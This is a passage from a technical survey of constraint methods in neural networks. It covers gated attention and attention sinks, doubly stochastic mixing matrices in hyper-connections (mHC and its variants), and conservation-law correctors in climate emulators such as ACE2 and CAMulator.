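Gating made training much more stable. At a learning rate of 0.008, a 1.7-billion-parameter model without gates diverged during a trillion-token run, while the gated version trained normally. Gating also cut the average size of the largest activations from 1,053 to 94. The team suggests that smaller activations have smaller rounding errors in bfloat16, which may explain the stability.

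On RULER, a test of retrieval from long texts, the gated model scored 79.8 and the ungated model 79.5 at 32,000 tokens, the longest length they had trained on. After a further adjustment that extended both models to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ungated model 31.7. So sinks did little harm at familiar lengths, but the score of the model that depended on them fell much further when the length was extended.

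*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reproduced the main effect in a pair of 2.8-billion-parameter models, where gating reduced the weight on the first token about 13-fold. Rizwan and colleagues did not reproduce it, but their models had only about a million parameters.

### Sinks as protection against over-mixing

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they slow over-mixing, their term for tokens becoming hard to tell apart after many layers of averaging. Every attention layer mixes information from other tokens into each token's activations, but a head that puts most of its weight on a token with a small value vector mixes in very little.

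Their theory predicts more sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads with a strong sink was 46% at 8 billion parameters, 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. When they trained models of 120 million parameters on texts of different lengths, longer texts produced more sinks. They also changed a single word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best". The effect spread much further across the other tokens when they had removed the opening marker that serves as the sink.

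That last test shows how a trained model uses its sink, but not that a model needs one, because removing a token that was always present in training does damage either way. In one of their own small models, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

The two accounts seem compatible. If over-mixing is the problem, a model needs heads that can contribute almost nothing, and under softmax a sink makes that possible. A gate does too. In the models of Qiu and colleagues, the best gates averaged only 0.116, so they suppressed most of what the heads retrieved. Those models lost their sinks and predicted text better. Models therefore seem to benefit from heads that can contribute almost nothing, whether through a sink or by other means.

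### Released models

Several open models available in 2026 relax the sum-to-one rule or reduce its effect. MiMo-V2-Flash uses the learned term from gpt-oss. Qwen3.5 puts a sigmoid gate on the quarter of its layers that use full softmax attention, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026). Its other layers use a form of linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size running memory and has no softmax weights.

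Moonshot's Kimi K3 has a similar mixture, with 69 linear layers and 24 gated ones, and accepts texts of up to a million tokens. Rizwan and colleagues point out that Moonshot's report on the model gives benchmark scores but no measurements of sinks, and that the published measurements for gated attention stop at 128,000 tokens.

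## Matrices whose rows and columns both sum to one

Dividing a list of positive numbers by its total makes it sum to one. Doing the same for every row and column of a square matrix is harder, because dividing the rows by their totals changes the column totals, and vice versa. A square matrix is called doubly stochastic if it has no negative entries and its rows and columns each sum to one. DeepSeek builds such matrices into its language models to keep signals at a steady size over many layers.

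### From one residual stream to several

In most deep networks, each layer adds its result to its input instead of replacing it:

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + F(xₗ).

This shortcut is called a residual connection. After many layers, the output is the original input, unchanged, plus the results of all the layers. Gradients also travel back along this path unchanged, which helps very deep networks train.

Hyper-connections, which Defa Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2024, replace this single stream of numbers with several parallel ones, usually four. If the rows of a matrix X hold the streams, a layer computes

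Xₗ₊₁ = HₗXₗ + wₗF(rₗXₗ).

The weights r combine the streams into one input for the layer, the weights w set how much of the layer's output each stream receives, and the matrix H mixes the existing streams. The model learns all three and adjusts them for each token. The layer needs no extra computation because its input has the ordinary width.

Every mixing matrix now multiplies the original streams before they reach the last layer. If each of 60 matrices enlarges a signal by 10%, their product enlarges it about 300-fold. If each shrinks it by 10%, only 0.2% of the signal remains.

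In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) observed this problem in a 27-billion-parameter model at DeepSeek. They measured the gain of the combined mixing matrices by the largest absolute row sum for forward signals and the largest absolute column sum for backward gradients. The gain should ideally be 1, but it peaked at about 3,000. The training loss also jumped at around step 12,000, when the gradients became unstable.

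### What the two conditions guarantee

Manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC) require every mixing matrix to be doubly stochastic. The entries in each row are non-negative and sum to one, so each new stream is a weighted average of the old ones. Each column also sums to one, so every old stream contributes equally in total and the mean of the streams stays the same.

If only the rows sum to one, the matrix can still change the mean of the streams and enlarge gradients. For example, a matrix with the rows (1, 0) and (1, 0) copies the first stream into both outputs, so it turns the values (1, 0) into (1, 1) and doubles their mean. Backpropagation multiplies gradients by the transposed matrix, so the first column's sum of 2 can double a gradient too.

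The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. For a doubly stochastic matrix, it is exactly one. By the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, every doubly stochastic matrix is a weighted average of permutation matrices, which only reorder the streams. Reordering a vector does not change its length, and a weighted average of vectors of the same length cannot be longer than they are, so the norm is at most one. It equals one because the matrix leaves a vector with equal entries unchanged.

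The product of two doubly stochastic matrices A and B is also doubly stochastic. If **1** is the vector of ones, then AB**1** = A**1** = **1**, so the rows of AB sum to one. The same argument works for the columns, and products of non-negative matrices are non-negative. The mixing path therefore cannot amplify a signal, however many layers the network has. The constraint doesn't limit the results that the layers themselves add to the streams.

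### Sinkhorn normalization

To produce such a matrix, mHC exponentiates every entry in a square table of logits, which makes them all positive. It then divides each column by its sum, then each row by its sum, and repeats both steps 20 times. Richard Sinkhorn proved in 1964 that every positive matrix has exactly one doubly stochastic rescaling of this kind, and the procedure converges to it.

Suppose there are two streams, with logits of 1.10 in the top left corner and 0 elsewhere. The exponentials are 3, 1, 1 and 1:

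| Step | First row | Second row | Row sums | Column sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3, 1 | 1, 1 | 4, 2 | 4, 2 |
| Divide columns | 0.75, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.5 | 1.25, 0.75 | 1, 1 |
| Divide rows | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.333, 0.667 | 1, 1 | 0.933, 1.067 |
| Divide columns | 0.643, 0.375 | 0.357, 0.625 | 1.018, 0.982 | 1, 1 |
| Divide rows | 0.632, 0.368 | 0.364, 0.636 | 1, 1 | 0.995, 1.005 |

The rows of the matrix approach (0.634, 0.366) and (0.366, 0.634). The procedure makes the sums it normalizes last exact up to rounding, but leaves some error in the others. mHC normalizes the rows last, so the remaining error is in its column sums.

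In this example, each round reduces the column error to about 7% of its previous size, so 20 rounds are far more than enough. *The Birkhoff Geometry of Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (Li, Sha and Yang, 2026) relates the speed to the second-largest singular value of the final matrix, which is the largest fraction of a difference between streams that the matrix can preserve. The matrix above turns the values (1, −1) into (0.268, −0.268), so its second-largest singular value is 0.268. Near the limit, each round multiplies the error by the square of this value, 0.072.

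A matrix that barely mixes the streams therefore takes the longest to normalize. With 0.99 on the diagonal and 0.01 elsewhere, the singular value is 0.98 and its square is 0.96, so twenty rounds can leave about 45% of an error.

*mHC-lite* (Yang and Gao, 2026) gives an example where 20 rounds of normalization fail badly. The first two rows of the starting matrix are both (½, α, α) and the third is (α, 1, 1), with α = 10⁻¹³. Normalization should end with the first two rows at (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) and the third at (0, 0.5, 0.5). After 20 rounds, the first two rows are still (0.91, 0.045, 0.045), and the columns sum to 1.82, 0.59 and 0.59 instead of 1.

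This happens because the tiny entries in the first two rows have to grow to 0.25, and each round multiplies them by at most about four. Five more rounds would bring the first column's sum down to 1.004. A fixed number of rounds can therefore stop just before the procedure succeeds, and checking the row sums would not reveal this.

### The 27-billion-parameter test

Xie and colleagues trained three versions of their 27-billion-parameter model, one with ordinary residual connections and two with four streams. With mHC, the peak gain of the combined matrices fell from nearly 3,000 to about 1.6. The remaining excess over 1 was in the backward direction, as expected when the column sums are inexact. The loss spike also disappeared, and the final training loss was 0.021 lower than the ordinary model's.

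| Benchmark | Ordinary residual | Unconstrained hyper-connections | mHC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 43.8 | 48.9 | 51.0 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 47.0 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.7 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 73.7 | 74.3 | 74.7 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 22.0 | 26.4 | 26.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 59.0 | 63.0 | 63.4 |
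| PIQA (physical common sense) | 78.5 | 79.9 | 80.5 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 54.3 | 56.3 | 57.6 |

Having four streams accounted for most of the improvement, raising the average from 53.1 to 56.7. The constraint raised it further to 57.6, but mainly contributed stability, which matters more as runs get longer and more expensive because a spike can ruin a run.

Four streams also require moving more data in and out of memory. DeepSeek's engineers wrote GPU programs that combine many small steps, including the whole Sinkhorn loop, and recompute intermediate results instead of storing them. With these programs, mHC increased training time by 6.7%, though Xie and colleagues do not say which model they compared it with. Yang and Gao take it to be the model with unconstrained hyper-connections, in which case mHC would add more than 6.7% to the training time of an ordinary residual network.

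DeepSeek then used mHC in DeepSeek-V4, which it released in April 2026.

### Exact matrices from permutations

Yang and Gao avoid the Sinkhorn loop by using the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem. Their method, mHC-lite, gives each permutation matrix a logit, turns the logits into weights with a softmax, and adds up the weighted matrices. For two streams, the only permutations are "keep" and "swap". Weights of 0.634 and 0.366 give the same matrix that the Sinkhorn example approached, but all four row and column sums are exactly one from the start. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights can approximate any doubly stochastic matrix as closely as desired.

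Four streams have 24 permutations, which is manageable, but the number grows factorially, and eight streams would need 40,320 (Dandachi and Diggs-Galligan, 2026, *go-mHC*). Liu, Zhang and Li (2026, *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections*) ran out of GPU memory at seven streams, where the method would have added two billion parameters to a model with fewer than one billion.

Yang and Gao also measured how far the column sums drift from one in trained mHC models. The sums were off by up to 100% in a single layer and by up to 220% across 24 layers. Liu and colleagues found similar errors in a 28-layer model, where the largest column sum was 2.0 in one layer and 3.6 for all the layers together.

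These figures look much worse than DeepSeek's 1.6, partly because Xie and colleagues averaged over all the tokens in a text, whereas Yang and Gao examined each token's matrices separately. Averaging hides the outliers, and most individual matrices had column sums close to one.

The exact row sums also limit the column sums. When matrices whose rows sum to one are multiplied, the rows of the product also sum to one, so with four streams its entries always total 4. No column can then sum to more than 4, and the spectral norm cannot exceed 2 at any depth. A gain of 3,000 is therefore impossible, even if Sinkhorn normalization stops after one round.

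This may be why the drift has had so little visible effect on the loss. Yang and Gao trained models of up to 0.36 billion parameters on about 1.3 billion tokens from each of two text collections. The validation losses of the largest were:

| Connections | OpenWebText | FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary residual | 3.242 | 3.240 |
| Unconstrained hyper-connections | 3.248 | 3.244 |
| mHC | 3.198 | 3.204 |
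| mHC-lite | 3.198 | 3.185 |

Across the three model sizes and two collections, mHC-lite had the lower loss three times, mHC twice, and they tied once. Apart from the 0.019 in the table, the differences were at most 0.006. In *TBP-mHC*, Lyubinin (2026) repeated one comparison with five random seeds and got losses of 3.483 for mHC and 3.487 for mHC-lite. Exact column sums therefore don't seem to improve predictions at this scale. The clearer advantage of mHC-lite is convenience, since it trained faster than unconstrained hyper-connections without special GPU code.

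### How trained models use the freedom

A doubly stochastic matrix can leave the streams unchanged, average them completely, or do anything in between. Liu and colleagues examined the matrices learned by a 0.75-billion-parameter model with the design of Alibaba's Qwen3. In both mHC and mHC-lite, the largest entry in a typical row was between 0.9 and 1, almost always on the diagonal, so the matrices had stayed close to the identity, which leaves every stream unchanged.

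The matrices had also started near the identity, because these implementations set the initial logits to 0 for the identity and −8 for everything else. In mHC-lite, this gives the identity a weight of 0.992. *cmHC* (2026) tested whether the identity is special by starting mHC-lite from other permutations, and the average matrix stayed near whichever permutation had the most weight at the start. This suggests that training moved the matrices slowly from their starting point, not that the models had learned to keep the streams separate.

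Li and colleagues offer an explanation. They prove that under gradient descent with very small steps, the entries of a Sinkhorn matrix change more slowly the closer the matrix is to a permutation. Softmax has the same weakness near the corners of the simplex.

A different initialization gives the opposite result. In *oHC*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) used an mHC implementation whose matrices start with every entry at 1/4. After training, the matrices mixed the streams so strongly that the product of 24 of them erased virtually all the differences between streams. The matrices in DeepSeek's 27-billion-parameter model were also far from the identity. Li and colleagues note that many entries of the single-layer matrices were between 0.05 and 0.5, and that all entries of the combined matrices were fairly close to 1/4.

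In *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a released model with 284 billion parameters and 43 layers, each with two mixing matrices. In the first 22 layers, a stream took on average about 9% of its content from the other streams at each mixing step, compared with about 2% in the remaining layers.

They then changed the matrices of the finished model and measured its perplexity on ordinary web text:

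| Change | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|
| Identity in layers 22–42 | 1.9% |
| Identity in layers 0–21 | 41.4% |
| Identity in all layers | 42.3% |
| Each matrix in layers 0–21 fixed at its average over many tokens | 0.2% |

The most surprising result is in the last row. A fixed matrix for each position in the network does almost as well as recomputing every matrix for every token with 20 Sinkhorn rounds each time. The later layers need almost no mixing.

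The 41% measures how much this trained model relies on its early matrices. It doesn't show that mixing is necessary, because Zhao and colleagues did not retrain the model after the change. A network trained with the identity from the start could learn to work without mixing. Its streams would still exchange information, since each layer reads from several streams and writes to several.

Two groups trained such networks. Guo and colleagues found that the identity did slightly better than mHC, but by less than their threshold for a real difference. Liu and colleagues trained three models of 0.75 to 1.5 billion parameters, whose average benchmark scores were 46.6%, 49.3% and 49.5% with the identity and 46.1%, 49.4% and 49.5% with mHC. At these sizes, learned doubly stochastic mixing appears to add little to the benefit of having four streams.

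Xie and colleagues had instead attributed 0.022 of the 0.027 total reduction in loss from unconstrained hyper-connections to the mixing matrix. But they switched the matrix on first and never tested the reading and writing weights without it, so the 0.022 may include improvement that the weights could have achieved on their own.

### Mixing without averaging

The doubly stochastic constraint prevents amplification but lets differences between the streams fade, which may explain these results. The two-stream matrix from the Sinkhorn example keeps the mean of the streams but reduces their difference to 27% of its previous value at every layer, so only 0.1% is left after five layers. Li and colleagues prove that if all entries of a four-stream matrix are at least 0.02, fewer than 10% of the original differences remain after 30 layers. Permutations are the only doubly stochastic matrices that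 preserve every difference, but they reorder the streams without mixing them.

Negative entries remove this conflict. The following matrix mixes three streams, and all its rows and columns sum to one:

| | Old stream 1 | Old stream 2 | Old stream 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New stream 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| New stream 2 | −1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| New stream 3 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 2/3 |

It is also orthogonal, so it leaves the length of every vector unchanged. It therefore preserves both the mean and the differences exactly, no matter how many times one applies it.

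Liu and colleagues allow matrices of this kind in their spectral-sphere method, which keeps the row and column sums and the spectral norm at one but lets entries be negative. Each matrix combines a fixed part that averages the streams with a learned part that acts only on their differences, and a bounded function keeps the learned part's singular values below one. The network can then learn which differences to preserve and which to reduce. On the three models, average benchmark accuracy was 47.1%, 50.2% and 50.7%, about one point above mHC each time. This gain is modest, and the tests are noisy. On MMLU, for instance, every version scored about 25%, the expected score from guessing among four options.

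Guo and colleagues keep only the condition on length and drop the sums altogether. Their matrices are rotations of four-dimensional space, which they compute from two lists of four numbers, each rescaled to length one. This takes no iterations, and zero logits give exactly the identity. They trained models with 3.9 billion parameters, of which 0.4 billion are active for any one token, and scored them on 16 benchmarks by the number of bits needed to encode each byte of the correct answers:

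| Mixing matrix | Bits per byte (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| None (single stream) | 1.092 |
| Doubly stochastic (mHC) | 1.080 |
| Identity | 1.072 |
| Rotation | 1.053 |

Two runs that differed only in their random seed gave a standard deviation of 0.0065, and the team counts a difference as real only if it exceeds twice that. Rotation's improvement over each of the three alternatives exceeds this threshold, but the improvement of mHC over a single stream does not. However, two runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, and the mHC version may have performed worse because it started at complete averaging.

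Liu and colleagues had also tried orthogonal matrices and found no such advantage. Their scores averaged 46.8%, 49.5% and 49.2%, about the same as for mHC, and the gradients were large and unsteady throughout training. They blame the loss of the sum conditions, since an orthogonal matrix need not preserve the mean. Guo and colleagues had a similar problem and traced it to one scaling parameter, whose gradient was far larger than all the others until they froze it. Liu and colleagues left the corresponding parameter trainable, which may be why the two groups disagree.

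Other methods keep the matrix doubly stochastic and aim for an exact formula that takes less computation. Lyubinin fills in the matrix one entry at a time, as in a transport problem where each row supplies one unit and each column needs one unit. For each entry, the program computes the range of values that still allows every row and column to sum to one, and a sigmoid of one logit sets the entry's position in that range. The last entry of each row and the last row then follow by subtraction. The ranges ensure that these remainders are never negative, whereas the water share in the land-cover example could be.

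With three streams and all logits at zero, each freely chosen entry is the midpoint of its allowed range. The first row is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), and the other two are both (0.25, 0.375, 0.375). As with stick-breaking, the result depends on the order in which the entries are filled, which here favours the top left entry. The method needs only nine logits for four streams, the smallest number that can describe every doubly stochastic 4×4 matrix. However, it is slower because the entries must be computed one after another. In Lyubinin's tests, most variants came within about 0.01 of mHC's loss.

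Dandachi and Diggs-Galligan start from an orthogonal matrix and square its entries. Each row and column of an orthogonal matrix has length one, so its squared entries sum to one. Squaring the three-stream matrix above gives entries of 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9 in every row and column. Squaring alone cannot produce every doubly stochastic matrix, so they use a larger orthogonal matrix and average the squares within blocks. Larger blocks let the method produce more of the doubly stochastic matrices. They have tested the method in a language model of only 30 million parameters.

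| Method | Row and column sums | Negative entries | Logits for four streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinkhorn (mHC) | Rows exact, columns approximate | No | 16 |
| Weighted permutations (mHC-lite) | Exact | No | 24 |
| Transport | Exact | No | 9 |
| Squared orthogonal matrix, 2×2 blocks | Exact | No | 28 |
| Spectral sphere | Exact | Yes | 9 |
| Rotation | Not constrained | Yes | 8 |
| Identity | Exact | No | 0 |

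*cmHC* keeps the permutations of mHC-lite but smooths them, for example by replacing each 1 with 0.97 and each 0 with 0.01. Every stream then contributes at least 1% to every other. Too much mixing makes the streams alike, so the method smooths the permutations only in the early layers. This fits the finding that DeepSeek-V4-Flash depends on its early matrices but hardly on its later ones. *cmHC* reports lower training losses in models of up to 300 billion parameters.

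Some developers have chosen simpler designs. Zhao and colleagues note that Tencent's Hy4-preview has four streams and uses the identity as its mixing matrix, which meets both sum conditions without any computation. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next also has four streams, but connects them with learned gates instead of a doubly stochastic matrix.

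## Conservation laws and other linear equalities

The rule that some numbers must sum to one is a simple linear equality. Such equalities can be written as Ay = b, where y is the list of outputs, each row of the matrix A holds the coefficients of one equation, and b holds the required totals. For the land shares, A is the single row (1, 1, 1) and b is 1. Conservation laws often have the same form. For example, the water that evaporates into a column of air must equal the rain that falls from it plus the increase in the water it holds. If a network receives the evaporation as an input and predicts the other two, b is the evaporation, so it changes from one example to the next.

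Softmax cannot enforce most of these laws, because quantities such as a change in temperature can be negative and the coefficients in A are rarely all one. Designers instead have the network predict some of the outputs and solve the equations for the rest, or they project all the outputs onto the set of values that satisfy the equations.

### Completion and projection

In completion, the network predicts some outputs and a fixed layer computes the rest, one for each independent equation. If u holds the predicted outputs and v the computed ones, the equations become Bu + Cv = b, where B and C are the matching columns of A. The layer returns

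v = C⁻¹(b − Bu).

The designer can choose any outputs for v as long as C has an inverse. In the land example, C is 1, and the layer computes the water share as one minus the other two shares.

In projection, the network predicts every output, and the layer replaces y with the nearest point z that satisfies the equations:

z = y − Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹(Ay − b).

The formula comes from minimizing half the squared distance between z and y, with one Lagrange multiplier per equation. Setting the derivatives with respect to z to zero gives z = y − Aᵀλ, and substituting this into Az = b gives λ = (AAᵀ)⁻¹(Ay − b). For the example pixel, Ay − b is the violation of 0.2 and AAᵀ is 3, so the layer subtracts 0.2/3 from each share. *Expressing linear equality constraints in feedforward neural networks* derives the same kind of expression and treats the multipliers as extra hidden units, whose connection weights to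 the outputs are the fixed numbers in A.

The methods differ in which outputs absorb the excess:

| Method | Forest | Cropland | Water | Where the excess of 0.2 goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw outputs | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.10 | |
| Completion | 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.10 | All to water |
| Projection | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.03 | A third to each |
| Division by the sum | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.08 | In proportion to each share |

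All three results follow from one formula, y − WAᵀ(AWAᵀ)⁻¹(Ay − b), where the diagonal matrix W sets how freely each output can change. Equal weights give the projection, putting all the weight on water gives the completed shares, and weights equal to the raw outputs give division by the sum. The choice of weights matters when the outputs have different units, because switching a temperature from degrees to thousandths of a degree changes which point is nearest.

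Suppose the raw outputs have independent errors of equal variance. Completion leaves the variance unchanged for forest and cropland but doubles it for water, because water's error combines both of theirs. Projection reduces all three variances by a third. If the true shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the squared errors in the example add up to 0.02 for the raw outputs, 0.06 after completion and 0.007 after projection. By Pythagoras' theorem, projection never moves the output vector further from the true values if those values satisfy the equations.

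That comparison applies to fixed raw outputs. A network trained through a completion layer can learn forest and cropland shares that also make the water share accurate. Both constructions can produce every output that satisfies the equations.

Neither construction guarantees non-negative shares. The projected water share was positive only because the raw share exceeded 0.2/3. Raw outputs of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.05 project to 0.68, 0.38 and −0.07, and changing the −0.07 to zero raises the sum to 1.07. Sparsemax avoids this problem on the simplex, but other combinations of equalities and limits need more complex layers.

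### Four laws in a column of air

Most later work on built-in conservation laws refers to the comparison by Beucler and colleagues. Climate models divide the atmosphere into columns tens of kilometres wide or more, which is too coarse to represent individual clouds, so they have to approximate how clouds move heat and water within each column. The team trained neural networks to make this approximation, using data from a simulation of an ocean-covered planet in which a small, detailed cloud model ran inside every column. They took 42 million training samples from the first simulated year, and 42 million each for validation and testing from the second.

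Each sample describes one column at one moment. The network receives 304 numbers, such as temperature and humidity at 30 levels, and returns 218, which include the rates of heating and moistening at each level, the radiation at the top and bottom, and the rain. The inputs and outputs are linked by four conservation laws, for energy, water, solar radiation and the longwave radiation that the Earth and its atmosphere emit. Under the solar law, for instance, the sunlight entering at the top minus the sunlight reaching the surface must equal the sunlight that the 30 levels absorb.

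The constrained network predicts 214 outputs and completes the other four in order:

1. The solar law gives the sunlight at the surface.
2. The longwave law gives the longwave radiation at the surface.
3. The water law gives the change in humidity at the lowest level.
4. The energy law gives the heating at the lowest level, using the results of the first three steps.

The other networks had the same five hidden layers of 512 units, with or without a penalty on the squared violation. Both columns below are in squared watts per square metre:

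| Model | Mean squared error | Mean squared violation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 290 | 28 |
| Network, no constraint | 149 | 90 |
| Network, penalty weight 0.01 | 151 | 38 |
| Network, penalty weight 0.99 | 380 | 3 |
| Network with completion | 152 | 0.0000000009 |

A mean squared violation of 90 corresponds to a typical imbalance of about 9.5 watts per square metre. In an earlier paper, *Achieving Conservation of Energy in Neural Network Emulators for Climate Modeling*, Beucler, Rasp and colleagues (2019) point out that realistic climate change simulations respond to a carbon dioxide forcing of the order of one watt per square metre. Imbalances in different columns may partly cancel, but the unconstrained network does not ensure this. The penalty reduced the imbalances but made the network less accurate, whereas completion removed them with almost no loss of accuracy.

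A linear regression fitted perfectly by least squares would obey all four laws exactly. The linear baseline, a network without its nonlinear steps, had a violation of 28, probably because its training stopped short of the best fit.

Completion also gave the lowest error for one of the quantities that the laws constrain, the total heating and moistening term in the energy law. It did not give the lowest error for the separate parts of that term or for rain, which is hard to predict from the inputs.

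The drawback was larger errors in the computed outputs. The team trained five versions that computed the humidity and heating at different heights from the constraints, and each version did worst, relative to the others, at the heights it computed this way. Multiplying the squared errors of the computed outputs by a factor β of about 2 in the loss reduced the problem with little loss of overall accuracy. With β = 20, the other outputs had so little weight in the loss that the mean squared error rose from about 150 to 240.

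They also tested a less demanding option, completing the outputs only after training. For five pairs of networks, they compared the errors of the ten humidity and heating outputs that the equations supplied. Training through the completion layer gave the lower error for nine of the ten, in one case 44 compared with 240. The error over all outputs differed by less than 3%, as expected when the layer computes only four of the 218 outputs. Training through the layer is worth the extra effort mainly if those few outputs matter.

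### A warmer climate

A hard constraint holds for inputs unlike anything in the training data, so it is natural to hope that the predictions stay accurate there too. The 2019 paper tested this by warming the surface of the simulated planet by 4 °C:

| Model | Squared error, original climate | Squared error, warmer climate | Squared violation, warmer climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 295 | 747 | 265 |
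| No constraint | 156 | 633 | 300,000 |
| Penalty weight 0.01 | 154 | 471 | 2,000 |
| Penalty weight 0.5 | 177 | 496 | 470 |
| Completion | 169 | 567 | 0.000000002 |

Beucler and colleagues concluded that the constraints helped the networks generalize. The constrained networks had lower errors than the unconstrained one, but the penalties helped more than completion did. Every network's error rose to at least about three times its original value.

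A year later, the group looked at the tropics, where the warmed planet is hotter than anything in the training data. In *Towards Physically-Consistent, Data-Driven Models of Convection*, Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues (2020) report that networks of all three kinds failed there, for example by overestimating the moistening by a factor of five. The 2021 comparison includes a warning that obeying conservation laws doesn't guarantee good predictions far outside the training set. Four equations leave 214 of the 218 outputs free, and a network can get all of those wrong while still satisfying the equations.

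Changing the inputs helped more. Warm air can hold far more water vapour than cool air, so the absolute humidity in the warmer tropics was outside the training range. Relative humidity, the amount of vapour as a fraction of the maximum, changes much less as the climate warms. Networks given relative humidity, with outputs rescaled in a similar way, made much smaller errors, but they still did not reproduce the upward shift of convection with warming.

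### Correctors in climate emulators

Newer networks replace the whole atmospheric model instead of one part of it. They predict the state of the global atmosphere a few hours ahead, take that prediction as the next input, and repeat this to simulate days or decades. Small imbalances at each step can add up to a large one. Several of these emulators correct the predicted fields after every step so that the global budgets balance.

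ACE2, an emulator from Ai2, is the best-studied example. *Examining Fast Radiatively Driven Responses Using Machine-Learning Weather Emulators* (2026) describes two of its corrections. ACE2 keeps the mass of dry air constant by subtracting the same amount from the surface pressure everywhere, which is a projection if grid cells are weighted by area. It balances the water budget by multiplying the rain everywhere by a single factor, which works like division by the sum.

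The choice of which quantity to adjust can matter as much as the conservation law itself. In the same study, the researchers also balanced the water budget by rescaling evaporation instead of rain. When they quadrupled the carbon dioxide, the emulator's rapid response had the wrong sign. Rescaling rain did not give a correct response either, so they changed the architecture and kept the water constraint just to keep the budget balanced.

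*Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (2026) adds an energy correction that shifts the temperature by the same amount everywhere, partly because an earlier version of ACE2 had clearly failed to conserve energy after a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide. The correction is introduced only in the last phase of training, once the emulator predicts the terms of the energy budget well.

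Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Predictor-Corrector Dependence in Hard-Constrained Climate Emulators*, measured what ACE2's corrector achieves. They continued the training of the released model for 2,400 steps, with or without the corrector, and then ran three-day forecasts:

| | With corrector | Without corrector |
|---|---|---|
| Largest drift in dry-air pressure | 0.06 pascals | 1,332 pascals |
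| Average error in the water budget | 0.0000001 mm per day | 6.9 mm per day |
| Share of the globe with negative rain | 0% | 33.1% |

A drift of 1,332 pascals means gaining or losing more than 1% of the atmosphere's mass in three days. The comparison probably exaggerates how badly an unconstrained emulator would do, because the released model was trained with the corrector and had only 2,400 steps to adapt to working without it.

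The effect on forecast accuracy was much smaller. With the corrector, errors after one day were 1.0% lower for temperature near the ground, 2.6% lower for rain, and 4.8% lower for the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure level, a standard measure of large-scale weather. After three days, the improvements were 0.7% for temperature, zero for rain, and 0.9% for pressure-level height. Over 10 and 30 days, rain errors were about 2% higher with the corrector. Zhang and colleagues also tested deliberately misplaced corrections, such as ones shifted in longitude. These did worse than the genuine corrections, so the gains depended on putting the adjustment in the right place.

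### Errors that a corrector hides

*CAMulator* (2025) introduced an emulator that conserves global mass, water and energy and stays numerically stable however long it runs. When its developers trained it further in 2026, the water corrector hid a fault for 18 passes through the training data. *Hard conservation correctors can hide a degrading model when training autoregressive emulators* (Chapman, Schreck and Sha, 2026) describes how they found it.

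The corrector multiplies the predicted rain by

r = (evaporation − increase in stored water) / rain,

where all three are global totals. The water budget balanced to machine precision after every step, so training seemed to be going well. Meanwhile, the necessary correction, r − 1, had grown from 2.4% to 24.1%. The network's own rain had fallen from 4.0% below the correct total to 19.8% below it. The corrected rain looked better than ever, at 0.5% below the correct total, because 0.802 × 1.241 is 0.995.

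The fault arose because the loss used only the corrected rain. If the network halves its raw rain everywhere, r doubles and the corrected rain stays the same. The loss therefore doesn't depend on the overall amount of raw rain, and any other influence in training can push that amount away from the truth. The team did not establish why it drifted downward, but one of their suggestions is that squared error favours underestimates when it is hard to predict where heavy rain will fall.

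Projection has the same weakness. The raw outputs 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 project to the same point as 1.7, 1.4 and 1.1, so both give the same loss. In completion, different predictions always give different final outputs, so training can correct each prediction. Adding a constant to all the logits also leaves the output of softmax unchanged, but logits have no physical meaning, so a drift in them does little harm.

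Chapman and colleagues fixed the fault by applying the loss to the raw rain and adding a penalty on (r − 1)², while keeping the corrector for the delivered forecast. The necessary correction fell below 1% after one more pass through the data and stayed small for the next 64. In short follow-up runs, either change was enough on its own, while a run with neither soon needed corrections of 60% to 70%. A penalty is useful alongside a hard constraint here because it keeps the raw output sensible while the corrector makes the budget exact.

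They have not shown that the corrected forecasts got worse. The danger is that total rain comes to depend entirely on the predicted evaporation and stored water, and that a single global factor cannot repair errors that differ between regions. They recommend recording the size of the correction as well as the balanced budget, and adding up global totals in 32-bit arithmetic or better. Summing in bfloat16 shifted the measured correction by 0.2% on average.

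ACE2's rain corrector works the same way, and the published checks of that model used only corrected output. Zhang and colleagues examined the uncorrected output by switching the corrector off in trained models. Models trained with the corrector had rain errors 60% larger than models trained without it after one day, and 7% larger after three days. After 10 and 30 days, their rain errors were 13% and 16% smaller, although the team had predicted that the gap would keep growing. This reversal, which is still unexplained, appeared in all three training runs. At 10 days it held only for rain, and the models trained with the corrector still had larger errors in temperature and pressure height.

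As in CAMulator, training on the raw rain helped. Over nine runs, adding a loss term for the raw rain changed the three-day gap from 4.9% worse to 4.4% better and slightly improved the corrected one-day forecasts.

The dependence can be much stronger. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on a heat-flow problem with 101 outputs that must sum to zero, using a layer that subtracts their mean. When they removed the layer from the trained network, its error was 27 times that of a network trained without the layer. This is expected with a projection, since the loss never depended on the mean of the raw outputs.

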